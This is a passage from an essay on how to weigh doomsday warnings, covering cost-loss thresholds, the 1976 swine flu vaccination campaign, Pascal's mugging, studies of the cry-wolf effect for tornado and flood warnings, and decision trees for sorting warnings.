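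The same arithmetic gives the number of false alarms worth accepting for each real one. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as running out to look for a wolf, the villagers should accept up to 99 wasted trips for each attack they prevent. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online retelling of the fable, the villagers find no wolf the first two times, stay in bed the third time and get eaten. If the boy's 5% was accurate, there was a 90% chance that there would be no wolf either of the first two times, so the villagers had almost no evidence against him.

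A reader of the parable distinguishes between a boy who tells the village that there is a standing 5% chance of a wolf on any evening and a boy who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance that one is there has reached 5%. People will soon ignore the second boy, as they would an oversensitive car alarm. False alarms therefore also do harm by making people less likely to respond. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that where this happens, forecasters do better to warn only at a probability above the cost-loss ratio. Most people who make doomsday claims are more like the first boy, since they usually describe a danger that will last for years. Villagers who believe him should build a fence once instead of running out every night.

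### Acting on a danger without believing in it

Someone can take burdensome precautions against a disaster without being convinced it will happen, though people sometimes assume that conviction and mock it. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, illustrate this by imagining the actor George Clooney in a bar, where a missed romance would be so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he needs only a 1% chance of success to approach a woman. If he knows that exactly 2% of women would welcome him, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time, which makes him look deluded even though his beliefs are accurate.

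McKay and Efferson also work out how weak a belief can be and still justify caution. If wrongly ignoring a danger costs *z* times as much as wrongly acting on it, caution is the better choice on average when the probability of the danger is above 1/(1 + *z*). In the example with a threshold of 1%, wrongly ignoring the danger costs 99,000 more than acting on it would have, and wrongly acting costs 1,000, so *z* is 99 and the formula also gives 1%. As *z* rises, the threshold falls fastest at first. It drops from 50% when the errors cost the same to 10% when ignoring the danger costs nine times as much, so even a modest difference in cost has a large effect on what a sensible person does.

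*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment in Zurich that tested whether people respond to costs in this way. Nearly all of the 670 participants had to guess whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a one-in-three chance, and each guesser received a private signal that was right 60% of the time. A red signal raised the probability of red to 43%. When either error cost 6 francs, red was the better guess only above 50%, so a red signal was not enough. In other sessions, wrongly guessing blue cost 12 francs and wrongly guessing red still cost 6. This lowered the threshold to 33%, so the same signal made red the better guess.

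Participants guessed red much more often when missing it led to a larger loss. The researchers also described some of the payoffs as rewards and punishments to trigger a supposed evolved tendency to suspect hidden agents, but this wording had no detectable effect. The larger loss was enough to make participants more cautious, without a distorted view of the odds.

In other settings, the stakes may distort what people believe. *Possessing potential weapons (still) heightens anger perception* repeats and extends a study in which people judged someone holding garden shears or a kitchen knife to be angrier than someone holding a harmless object. Fox (2024) suggests that people learn from experience and from their culture which errors are harmful, and adjust how much evidence they require. None of these mechanisms is a reason to trust a gut feeling about human extinction, whether dread or boredom,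 because selection and experience can adjust our reactions only to dangers that recur and leave survivors.

### The price of a false alarm in 1976

So far false alarms have had minor consequences, but the American campaign against swine flu is the standard example of one with serious consequences. Blood tests at Fort Dix indicated that the new virus had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. On 13 March 1976, officials sent the health secretary a memo that made the cost-loss argument almost explicitly, saying that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives the insiders' account. David Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control at the time, and the next health secretary dismissed him.

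The campaign had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Newspapers reported the cost as $1.9 billion because Congress had approved the money as part of a larger bill, and the public kept believing that figure. By December the virus still showed no sign of spreading, but doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December.

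*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the reported increase as about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, and vaccinated people as 7.6 times as likely as others to develop the disease. For 45 million vaccinated people, that is about 450 extra cases. Between 3% and 10% of patients die, which suggests 14 to 45 deaths. About one patient in five still can't walk after six months.

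These harms are serious, but they don't by themselves show that the decision was wrong. If the vaccine would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic, then counting only deaths, the campaign was worth starting as long as the chance of a pandemic was above a threshold of 0.14% to 0.45%. Even if the money and the injuries made the total harm ten times as large, the threshold would be below 5%, and many experts at the time thought a pandemic was considerably more likely than that. Sencer and Millar still conclude that officials should "err on the side of overreaction" when lives are at stake.

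That conclusion leaves out a cheaper option, which was to make the vaccine and store it. One member of the government's advisory committee wanted to do this, but it was not among the memo's four alternatives. Officials did have to decide quickly about production, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, as they did every year. After that, they could not have resumed production for several months. But making the vaccine didn't commit officials to vaccinating the whole country. They could have produced the doses in spring, watched for the virus through the summer, and vaccinated people once it appeared somewhere else.

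Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government, describes in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* his "unyielding position" against stockpiling. Those who agreed with him feared that the virus would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. They also knew that in 1918 flu first broke out in April but did not become widespread until late summer, so a spring with few cases proved little. This argument was good in March but weaker by the autumn, when the injections began and no cases had appeared outside Fort Dix for more than half a year. Each month without new cases lowered the probability of a pandemic, while the expected harm from side effects stayed the same for each person vaccinated. A probability high enough to justify preparing for a danger does not justify every later step, so the people in charge need to check the threshold again before each one.

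### What precaution gives up and what it risks

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to precaution more generally, because people who avoid a new technology also lose its benefits, including any that would have made them safer. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar point in a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen says nobody could foresee where fire or the printing press would lead, and he thinks it was "on net, a good thing" that people went ahead with fire.

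*C* should include lost benefits. If a precaution costs 1,000 to carry out and also sacrifices benefits worth 9,000, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, and the listener needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 22 before acting. For a technology as useful as fire, the threshold for a complete ban would be very high. But lost benefits weaken the case for acting much more than the case for inquiry. The listener would give up the benefits only if a perfect inquiry found that the danger was real, so inquiry now has an expected cost of 51, while dismissal still costs 500. Societies can also learn from their mistakes with a technology such as fire, because each fire destroys only a house or a city, but they can't learn from a first serious mistake that kills everyone.

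Alexander objects to the step from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long starship approaching Earth, nobody would relax just because the outcome was unpredictable. Under the cost-loss rule, people who say they have no idea how probable a danger is can't also claim to know that its probability is below the threshold. However, Alexander also says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Applied to doomsday claims, that would put nearly all of them above nearly every threshold. The 50% rule suits his example, a statement made of nonsense words, but someone who has seen 200 similar claims fail is not totally uncertain.

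A precaution can also cause a catastrophe. Efferson and colleagues open with the witch trials of early modern Europe, in which zealots killed thousands of innocent people they took for agents of Satan, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified by citing weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. In both cases, people who believed the threatened loss was enormous would have thought almost any precaution worthwhile if they ignored the harm it would do.

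If acting carries a probability *r* of causing a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent, the threshold becomes *C*/*L* + *r*. With the original figures and an *r* of 0.5%, the threshold rises from 1% to 1.5%, and the required evidence ratio rises from about 2 to about 3. If *r* is greater than *p*, the probability of the danger, the precaution isn't worth taking even if *C* is zero. Raising *L* doesn't change this, because it shrinks only *C*/*L*. People who propose drastic measures in response to a doomsday claim, such as a war to prevent a war, therefore have to estimate *r* as carefully as *p*.

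Investigating a doomsday claim can itself be risky. For example, a laboratory that makes a modified virus to find out whether it would spread might let it escape. But most investigations involve reading, measuring or asking questions, which is far less dangerous than acting on a mistake.

### Many warnings and one budget

A government or charity hears many warnings and has to pay for its precautions from one budget. Suppose it hears 100 unrelated claims, each with a 0.5% chance of being true and with the same costs and losses as before. Acting on all of them costs 100,000. Dismissing them all costs 50,000 on average. Checking them all perfectly and acting only on the real ones costs 100 for the checks and an average of 500 for the precautions. A limited budget is a good reason not to act on every warning, but it makes checking more valuable, because checks help direct scarce money to the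 real threats.

The budget also changes the cost of acting. If a health service could use the same 1,000 to avert losses of 5,000 from ordinary disease, spending it on a doomsday claim costs 5,000. The threshold is then 5%, and the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 11 to reach it. Someone who compares each precaution only with doing nothing will approve too many.

Anyone can invent a doomsday claim in a minute, so an agency that promised to examine every claim could be swamped. If each check counts as a loss of 1, checking a million invented claims would mean a loss of a million, and checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about one claim in 99,000 is real. This is the best argument for the middle version of the dismissal rule, under which we decline to examine a claim but don't declare it false. The argument applies to prophecies, chain letters and anonymous posts, which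 take no effort to produce. It applies much less to a warning from a team that spent years collecting data, because few people would do that much work as a joke.

Checking takes less work than this suggests, because one inquiry covers every copy of a claim and, once published, can serve millions of readers. A listener can also use a decision tree, checking a few cues in order, to pick out the claims that deserve a full inquiry.

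### Stakes without limit

As the loss *L* grows, the threshold *C*/*L* shrinks towards zero, so someone who can claim arbitrarily large stakes can justify almost any demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his version, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the listener hands over five dollars.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the thought experiment with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000, with no upper limit. If he gives the mugger's promise one chance in a quadrillion, a promise of a quintillion happy days is worth 1,000 days on average, so by his own rule he should hand over his wallet. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magical promise with humanity's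 long-term future. Its mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies on the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act affects whether humanity survives.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to escape the mugger, and each has a price.

One response is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter. The mugger can then sway Pascal only up to a certain point, however much he promises. But as losses approach the ceiling, further losses hardly count. Someone with a low ceiling might be almost indifferent between a disaster that kills half of humanity and one that kills everyone.

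Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, he argues, people who follow expected value will in some situations almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists what this costs:

- The verdict depends on how people describe the world. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, someone would take a 1-in-2,000 risk of a pandemic seriously, but would ignore it after dividing it among ten strains with a 1-in-20,000 risk each.
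- A person no longer cares whether an ignored risk becomes smaller still.
- Nor does the person care whether the ignored disaster would be bad or far worse.
- The person will refuse any bet on the ignored event, however generous the odds.

*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel 2023) raises a further problem for ignoring small probabilities. In a lottery with a million different prizes, each outcome is improbable, but one of them must happen, so it makes no sense to ignore them all. Anyone who discounts small probabilities therefore needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure either fails to rule out paying the mugger or produces circular preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

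Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* bases the discount on the quality of the evidence. It argues that people rarely have evidence precise enough to give a very improbable event a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. The track record of doomsday claims is imprecise in this way, since we can't tell from 200 failed claims whether the chance of one being true is one in 10,000 or one in a billion. But 200 failures can't rule out a chance of 1% either, so imprecise evidence is as much a reason to doubt that the probability is tiny as it is to ignore a tiny probability.

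A penalty that grows with the stakes would answer the mugger's argument more directly. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people the listener could supposedly affect. Few people can be in a position to decide the fate of billions, so anyone who seems to be in that position is probably mistaken. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also suppress claims probable enough to deserve attention. An astronomer who found an asteroid on course for the Earth would have to start from odds of billions to one against her being able to affect so many people, so she might reject good measurements.

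In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) keeps most of the advice of expected value but drops its most extreme demands. He relies on stochastic dominance, where one option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. People who care about the total value in the world are already very uncertain about that total, whatever they do. Tarsney proves that with enough of this background uncertainty, many gambles with a higher expected value become dominant, so a rational person must take them, but gambles whose whole advantage depends on a sufficiently small probability of an extreme result do not. His approach therefore gives no guidance on whether to pay the mugger, since a person may do so or refuse without being irrational.

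None of these proposals justifies dismissing a claim with a probability of 1/202. A cut-off that high would rule out seat belts, which guard against a far smaller chance of a serious crash on any one trip. To call a doomsday claim a mugging, a critic has to show that its probability is millions of times lower, and a list of failed predictions is much too short to show that. The critic needs a reason specific to the claim. There is an obvious reason to doubt the mugger, because he would make the same promise whether or not it was true and can increase the reward simply by naming a bigger number.

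A doomsday claim can justify precautions even if the stakes are finite. A listener might reject arguments based on the trillions of lives that might be lived in the future and count only the eight billion people alive now. A precaution that would save all of them, but do as much harm as eight million deaths, would still be worth taking if the claim had more than a 0.1% chance of being true.

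## What repeated false alarms do to the people warned

The cost-loss rule treats each warning separately and assumes that people will respond to the next one as readily as to the last. If false alarms make people less likely to respond, a warning that was worth giving by itself may leave them less safe later. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. The best evidence on it comes from weather services, which keep records of their warnings and of what followed. Their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event followed, is about three-quarters for American tornado warnings.

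### When the villagers stop coming

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, adds impatience to the cost-loss model. Whenever the boy shouts, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Shouting therefore costs $60 and a wolf attack costs $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

That advice assumes that the villagers always come. Roulston and Smith therefore introduce a compliance rate, *q*, which is the probability that the villagers respond to a shout. If the chance of a wolf is *p*, the expected cost after a shout is:

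*q × C + (1 − q) × p × L*

The first part is the cost of turning out, and the second is the loss of sheep when the villagers stay in bed. If *q* never changes, the best threshold is still 10%, however low *q* is. But if false alarms reduce *q*, the boy can raise it by shouting only when he is surer. In the simplest version of the model, *q* equals his threshold, so villagers come 10% of the time if he shouts at 10% and 60% of the time if he waits for 60%. His estimates are also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Under these assumptions, the best threshold is about 58% when the cost is tiny compared with the loss. With the village's own cost-loss ratio of 10%, the same equations give 59% and these average costs:

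| When the boy shouts | How often the villagers respond | Average cost per evening |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | $300 |
| Above 10% | 10% of the time | $276 |
| Above 59% | 59% of the time | $199 |
| Above 10% | Always | $57 |

The boy saves the village $77 an evening by raising his threshold, even though he now keeps quiet about many real wolves. The village would save far more if the villagers were patient. The higher threshold therefore helps a warner cope with impatient listeners, but it doesn't justify their impatience. A villager who knows the boy's estimate should still act whenever it is above 10%.

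The even spread of estimates is unrealistic because it implies that a wolf comes on half of all evenings. Roulston and Smith's fuller version makes high probabilities rarer and varies how quickly listeners lose patience. Raising the threshold helps most when the event is fairly common and listeners are only mildly impatient. In their example of such a case, with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the best threshold is about 30%. Raising the threshold from 1% to that level increases compliance from about 40% to 79% and cuts the average cost by more than half.

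When the event is rare and listeners are very impatient, the saving falls below 5%. People then respond only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can almost never give. Most doomsday claims are of this kind. A scientist who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe but waits for 30% to protect her credibility may never warn anyone.

Roulston and Smith built a cry-wolf effect into their model, so its results aren't evidence that the effect exists. They acknowledge that researchers don't understand well how false alarms affect compliance with warnings.

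### Tornadoes and floods

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from American tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared places with different false alarm ratios, using more than 20,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected and injured 14% to 32% more. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

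*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) asked people whether they had acted to protect themselves, which casualty figures don't show. Between 2008 and 2010, the researchers completed 804 telephone interviews, covering 17 events, with residents of counties that had had a tornado or a tornado warning, usually within the previous few weeks. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The study estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

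Yet the same people seemed not to know that their warnings were often false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. A county's actual ratio did not predict its residents' ratings, and the ratings did not predict what residents did. People may learn from false alarms without being able to say how many they have had, or the counties may differ in some other way that affects behaviour. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

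A larger study, published by Lim, Liu and Egnoto in 2019, contradicts it. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. According to Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima's *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (2025), the actual false-alarm ratio had no significant effect on whether people protected themselves. Those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who studies weather warnings at the University of Illinois, reports the same pattern in NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026). He attributes people's fatigue more to repetitive or unhelpful warnings than to the number of warnings.

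Recent research on Japanese floods is just as divided. Kotani and colleagues examined 127 municipalities hit by the 2018 floods and found more deaths, injuries and property damage where the false alarm ratio was higher. But they had only one ratio for each of four prefectures, so the 127 municipalities share at most four values. Those values also come from the 2018 floods, and the researchers had to assume that earlier warnings were about as accurate. The study is therefore weak evidence that past false alarms caused the harm.

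Two surveys asked Japanese residents how often they thought flood warnings were false. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) found that among 997 people in Kyushu, those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to evacuate. The link was weaker among people who felt pleased or relieved when a flood didn't come. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025) found no significant effect among 419 residents of Chiba.

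### A small effect in the laboratory

Places with many false alarms may also differ in housing, wealth or attitudes to risk. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to good or bad forecasts. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,000 people in Britain played a game lasting ten seasons. In each season, players had 500 points and would lose them all if the climate turned extreme. They saw a forecast with a stated probability, and 60% or more counted as a warning. They then named the most they would pay for protection.

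For nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, another received too many warnings and another too few. About 25% of warnings were false in the accurate group and 58% in the group with too many. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast, and the players offered these average amounts:

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Points offered after a warning | Points offered after no warning |
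|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Too many warnings | 305 | 170 |
| Too few warnings | 349 | 202 |

The cry-wolf effect was therefore real but small, at 25 points or about 8%. It also lasted, since false alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as those in the last three.

Some loss of trust was sensible, because the second group received too many warnings. After a warning, the chance of an extreme season averaged 72.5% in the accurate group but only 43.5% in the second. A player who knew this and wanted the highest average payout would have offered about 360 points in the accurate group and 220 in the second. Players discounted the warnings much less than the forecasters' record justified, though they had only nine seasons to learn that record.

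In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide, with advice from a computer, whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Participants faced a large penalty if they withheld salt and the roads froze. They made worse decisions when the advice produced very many or very few false alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate slightly made no significant difference, so a forecaster who gives up some true warnings to reduce false alarms slightly may gain no trust.

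### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things. A death toll depends on buildings and rescue services as well as whether people heeded the warning. People who answer a survey after a storm may misremember what they did, and players in a game risk only a few pounds.

The public also can't easily observe the actual ratio. The US National Weather Service doesn't announce afterwards that a tornado warning was false, and someone who saw a violent storm may feel that the warning was right even if no tornado touched down. People also define false alarms differently, so two neighbours could hear the same warnings and count different numbers of them. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, 35% described a warning with no good basis, and nearly 7% thought of a siren test or a fault.

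Cause and effect may also be reversed. People who take shelter at every warning have more reason to notice the false ones, which could explain why Lim and colleagues' most cautious respondents reported the most false alarms. If about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false almost everywhere, the differences between counties may also be too small for residents to notice.

I think the experiments show that false alarms can reduce people's responses, but the field studies don't establish how large this effect is in practice. None of this evidence supports the fable's ending, in which two or three false alarms make everyone stay home.

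### What stated probabilities do to trust

A yes-or-no warning looks like a mistake whenever nothing happens. A forecaster who says 30% has told listeners to expect nothing seven times in ten, so she need not lose their trust after a quiet day. A stated probability also lets listeners choose their own thresholds for acting. A hospital can act at 5% and a farmer at 40%, whereas a yes-or-no warning has to use one threshold for both.

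Most of the experiments support stating the probability. In LeClerc and Joslyn's study, adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decision quality. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' game, the stated probability affected offers more than the history of false alarms did. As the probability rose, players who had seen too many warnings raised their offers about as steeply as players who had seen accurate ones.

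*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared advice given as a flat recommendation with advice given as a probability. Each of 240 students played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The chance of loss varied but averaged 50%, so when protection cost 75 tokens, it was best to take the risk except in unusually dangerous rounds. Flat recommendations were better at keeping students to the usual choice, but probabilities were better at getting them to abandon it when they should, because a flat recommendation conveyed false certainty and lost more credibility when it proved wrong. Giving both kept most of the benefit of each. Since acting on a doomsday claim means departing from one's usual course, this result favours stating the claim's probability along with any advice.

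*The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025), a master's thesis, found evidence to the contrary. Fields showed 347 people either traditional tornado warnings or maps shaded by probability. The traditional warnings produced stronger intentions to take protective action. But the shaded maps appeared to raise the sense of threat near the tornado and lower it farther away, so the weaker average intentions may partly reflect a better idea of who was in danger. Participants also reported little fatigue, and those who reported more of it trusted forecasters more.

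### From one weather service to many warners

People can learn how far to trust a weather service because they usually find out within hours whether it was right. One agency is responsible for all the warnings, and taking shelter is a small, predictable inconvenience. Doomsday claims come from many unrelated people, most of whom have made only one or two, and the precautions they call for may be expensive.

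One person's false alarm is weak evidence about another's reliability. Suppose half of all warners are careful and right one time in five, while the rest are careless and never right. A stranger's warning then has a 10% chance of being true. If one warner raises ten false alarms, the chance that he is careful falls from 50% to about 10%, and his next warning has only a 2% chance of being true. A warning from someone else, who used different data, still has a 10% chance. If we don't know how many warners are careful, his failures should also lower our estimate for the others, but by much less than for him.

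An alarm's unreliability, like the charge of self-interest, is no evidence that the danger is absent. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a Washington State town of about 2,000 people below a large dam. In July 2020 a crew accidentally set off the warning siren, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. The town had eight false alarms in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Residents had good reason to distrust the siren, even though the false alarms were no evidence about the dam's condition.

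Distrust can still spread between unrelated warnings if they reach people through the same channel. American authorities sent more than 84,000 alerts in the first decade of the country's mobile phone emergency alert system, some about storms and others about missing people. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that too many missing-person alerts could lead someone to switch alerts off and miss one about a deadly tornado. Newspapers and social media carry doomsday claims from both preachers and virologists, so readers who are tired of the preachers' claims may start ignoring the virologists' claims too.

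People who make doomsday claims have less reason to avoid false alarms than a weather service does. A weather service that warns too often loses its own audience. Someone who exaggerates a doomsday claim keeps the attention it attracts, while everyone else who gives warnings shares the loss of credibility. A careful scientist can't restore that credibility by warning less often, because other people will go on raising false alarms.

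Disasters that strike without warning normally help to restore caution. In a game run by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, players who had received too few warnings paid more for protection afterwards, whether or not the next forecast was a warning. People who survive a pandemic that nobody warned them about may react the same way. But nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it, so experience with extinction claims can only make people less responsive to them, however large the danger.

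## Sorting warnings by a few cues instead of dismissing them all

Listeners who are tired of false alarms can sort warnings by a few cues instead of heeding or ignoring them all. A cue is an easily checked feature that is more common among true warnings than false ones, or the reverse. Hospital doctors, who also face many possible emergencies and have little time, sort patients this way.

### A decision tree for heart patients

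A fast-and-frugal tree is a fixed sequence of questions in which at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) point out in *FFTrees* that once an answer triggers a decision, no further information can change it. Both answers to the last question lead to a decision, so a tree with three questions has four exits.

The standard example comes from Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* They studied 89 patients whom a small rural hospital admitted with suspected heart trouble. For each one, the doctors had to choose between the costly coronary care unit and an ordinary nursing bed. The tree asks:

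1. Does the heart trace show a change in the section called the ST segment? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, use an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of several other danger signs? If so, choose coronary care, and otherwise an ordinary bed.

Martignon, Erickson and Viale (2022), in *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction*, rebuild the tree one question at a time from the same patients, 15 of whom had heart attacks. Their figures give these results:

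| Rule | Sent to coronary care | Heart attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone | 89 | 15 | 74 |
| Send those with chest pain | 50 | 12 | 38 |
| Send those with an ST change | 33 | 13 | 20 |
| Send those with either sign | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Use the full tree | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The tree keeps 39 patients out of coronary care without missing a heart attack. But the researchers built it from these same patients, so it may do worse with new ones. Even if it had caught all 15 heart attacks in a new group of patients, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 18%.

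Green and Mehr were testing a card of probability charts, but doctors improved before they received it. After a talk explaining the charts, they sent far fewer patients to coronary care, and handing out the cards on alternate weeks made no further difference. Green and Mehr suggest that the talk had drawn attention to the signs that mattered. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the improvement, but knowing what to look for may provide much of a decision tree's benefit.

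### Caution and discrimination

A tree can be cautious without being good at telling real dangers from false ones. Luan and colleagues show that these two properties depend on different parts of the tree.

The order of a tree's exits determines how cautious the tree is. Suppose two trees ask the same questions in the same order, but the first sends every patient with a yes to question one to coronary care, while the second sends every patient with a no to an ordinary bed. Anyone the second tree sends to coronary care must have answered yes to question one, so the first tree sends them there too. The first tree therefore has at least as many hits and at least as many false alarms, whatever exits come later. Someone who fears misses more than false alarms should put the alarm exits early. With Green and Mehr's questions, the most cautious tree sends anyone with at least one of the three signs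 to coronary care, which works out at 79 of the 89 patients.

How well a tree discriminates depends mainly on the quality of its cues. Luan and colleagues measured discrimination by *d′*, the gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate after converting both to standard units. They compared 6,006 combinations of three cues, and the average quality of the cues alone explained 84% to 90% of the differences in *d′*. Overlap between cues reduced the average *d′* from 2.17 when they were unrelated to 1.76 when their correlation was 0.6. Adding two weaker cues to the best three made almost no difference.

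The exits had little effect on discrimination in these calculations, but they had a larger effect in the hospital data, where Green and Mehr's tree had a *d′* of 1.90 and the most cautious tree only 0.73. Changing the exits to make a tree more cautious can therefore sometimes reduce its discrimination.

Simple trees also work well when there are few past cases to learn from. In Luan and colleagues' simulations, a method that combined all the cues in the statistically ideal way needed about 200 past cases to outperform them. But choosing the best cues for even a simple tree requires some past warnings that came true, and hardly any doomsday claims have.

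### Dismissal as a tree with no questions

The rule of dismissing every warning is a decision tree with no questions and one outcome, "no danger". It never raises an alarm, so its hit rate and false alarm rate are both zero.

A rule can discriminate only if it gives one of its verdicts more often when the danger is real than when it isn't. The dismissal rule always gives the verdict "no danger", whether or not the danger is real, so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the agreement of Alexander's experts. Sending every patient to coronary care, whether or not they need it, has the same defect, even though the two rules are at opposite extremes of caution.

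Dismissal can still be the best policy. Suppose that a check finds a share *h* of real dangers, wrongly flags a share *f* of false claims, and costs *k*. If *p* is the starting probability, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would prevent, the average gain from checking a claim and acting only if the check flags it is:

*p × h × (L − C) − (1 − p) × f × C − k*

When a claim's starting probability is below the threshold for acting, blanket dismissal is the best policy exactly when this gain is zero or less for every check the listener could make, including combinations of checks and full inquiries. Even a check that takes no effort is useless if *h*/*f*, the likelihood ratio of its alarm, is too low to raise the probability to the threshold. In the earlier example, which needed a ratio of about 2, one cue with a ratio of 1.5 would not be enough, but two unrelated cues with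 that ratio would be, since 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

If someone predicts another rapture date using a discredited method, a listener might start by giving it a probability of one in a billion. Raising that to about 1 percent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million. No quick check can provide that, so the listener can dismiss the claim at once.

### Which cues have evidence behind them

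The most ambitious list of cues comes from Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy. Their book *Warnings* (2017) describes experts whose correct warnings officials ignored. It calls them Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke gives the example of Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University, who modelled storm surges and concluded that the levees around New Orleans could not withstand a hurricane as powerful as Katrina, which struck in 2005.

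From such cases, Clarke and Eddy developed a "Cassandra Coefficient" that covers the warner, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, Garber's (2017) review of the book, reports that the coefficient has 24 factors, which an analyst weighs by judgement rather than by a formula. Several factors, such as the warner's off-putting personality or the event never having happened before, explain why officials ignore a warning but may be just as common among false warnings.

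A bigger problem is that Clarke and Eddy's past cases are all warnings that came true. To find a cue's likelihood ratio, we also need to know how common the cue is among false warnings. Suppose 90% of vindicated warners had invited colleagues to refute them. The ratio is 9 if 10% of mistaken warners did the same, but 1 if 90% did. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor credits Clarke and Eddy with above-average skill at choosing which warnings to investigate, but doubts that they have explained how.

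In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) starts from a layperson's position instead of a list of disasters. He asks how someone who can't judge a technical dispute could reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with them. Together, the two works suggest four cues for doomsday claims.

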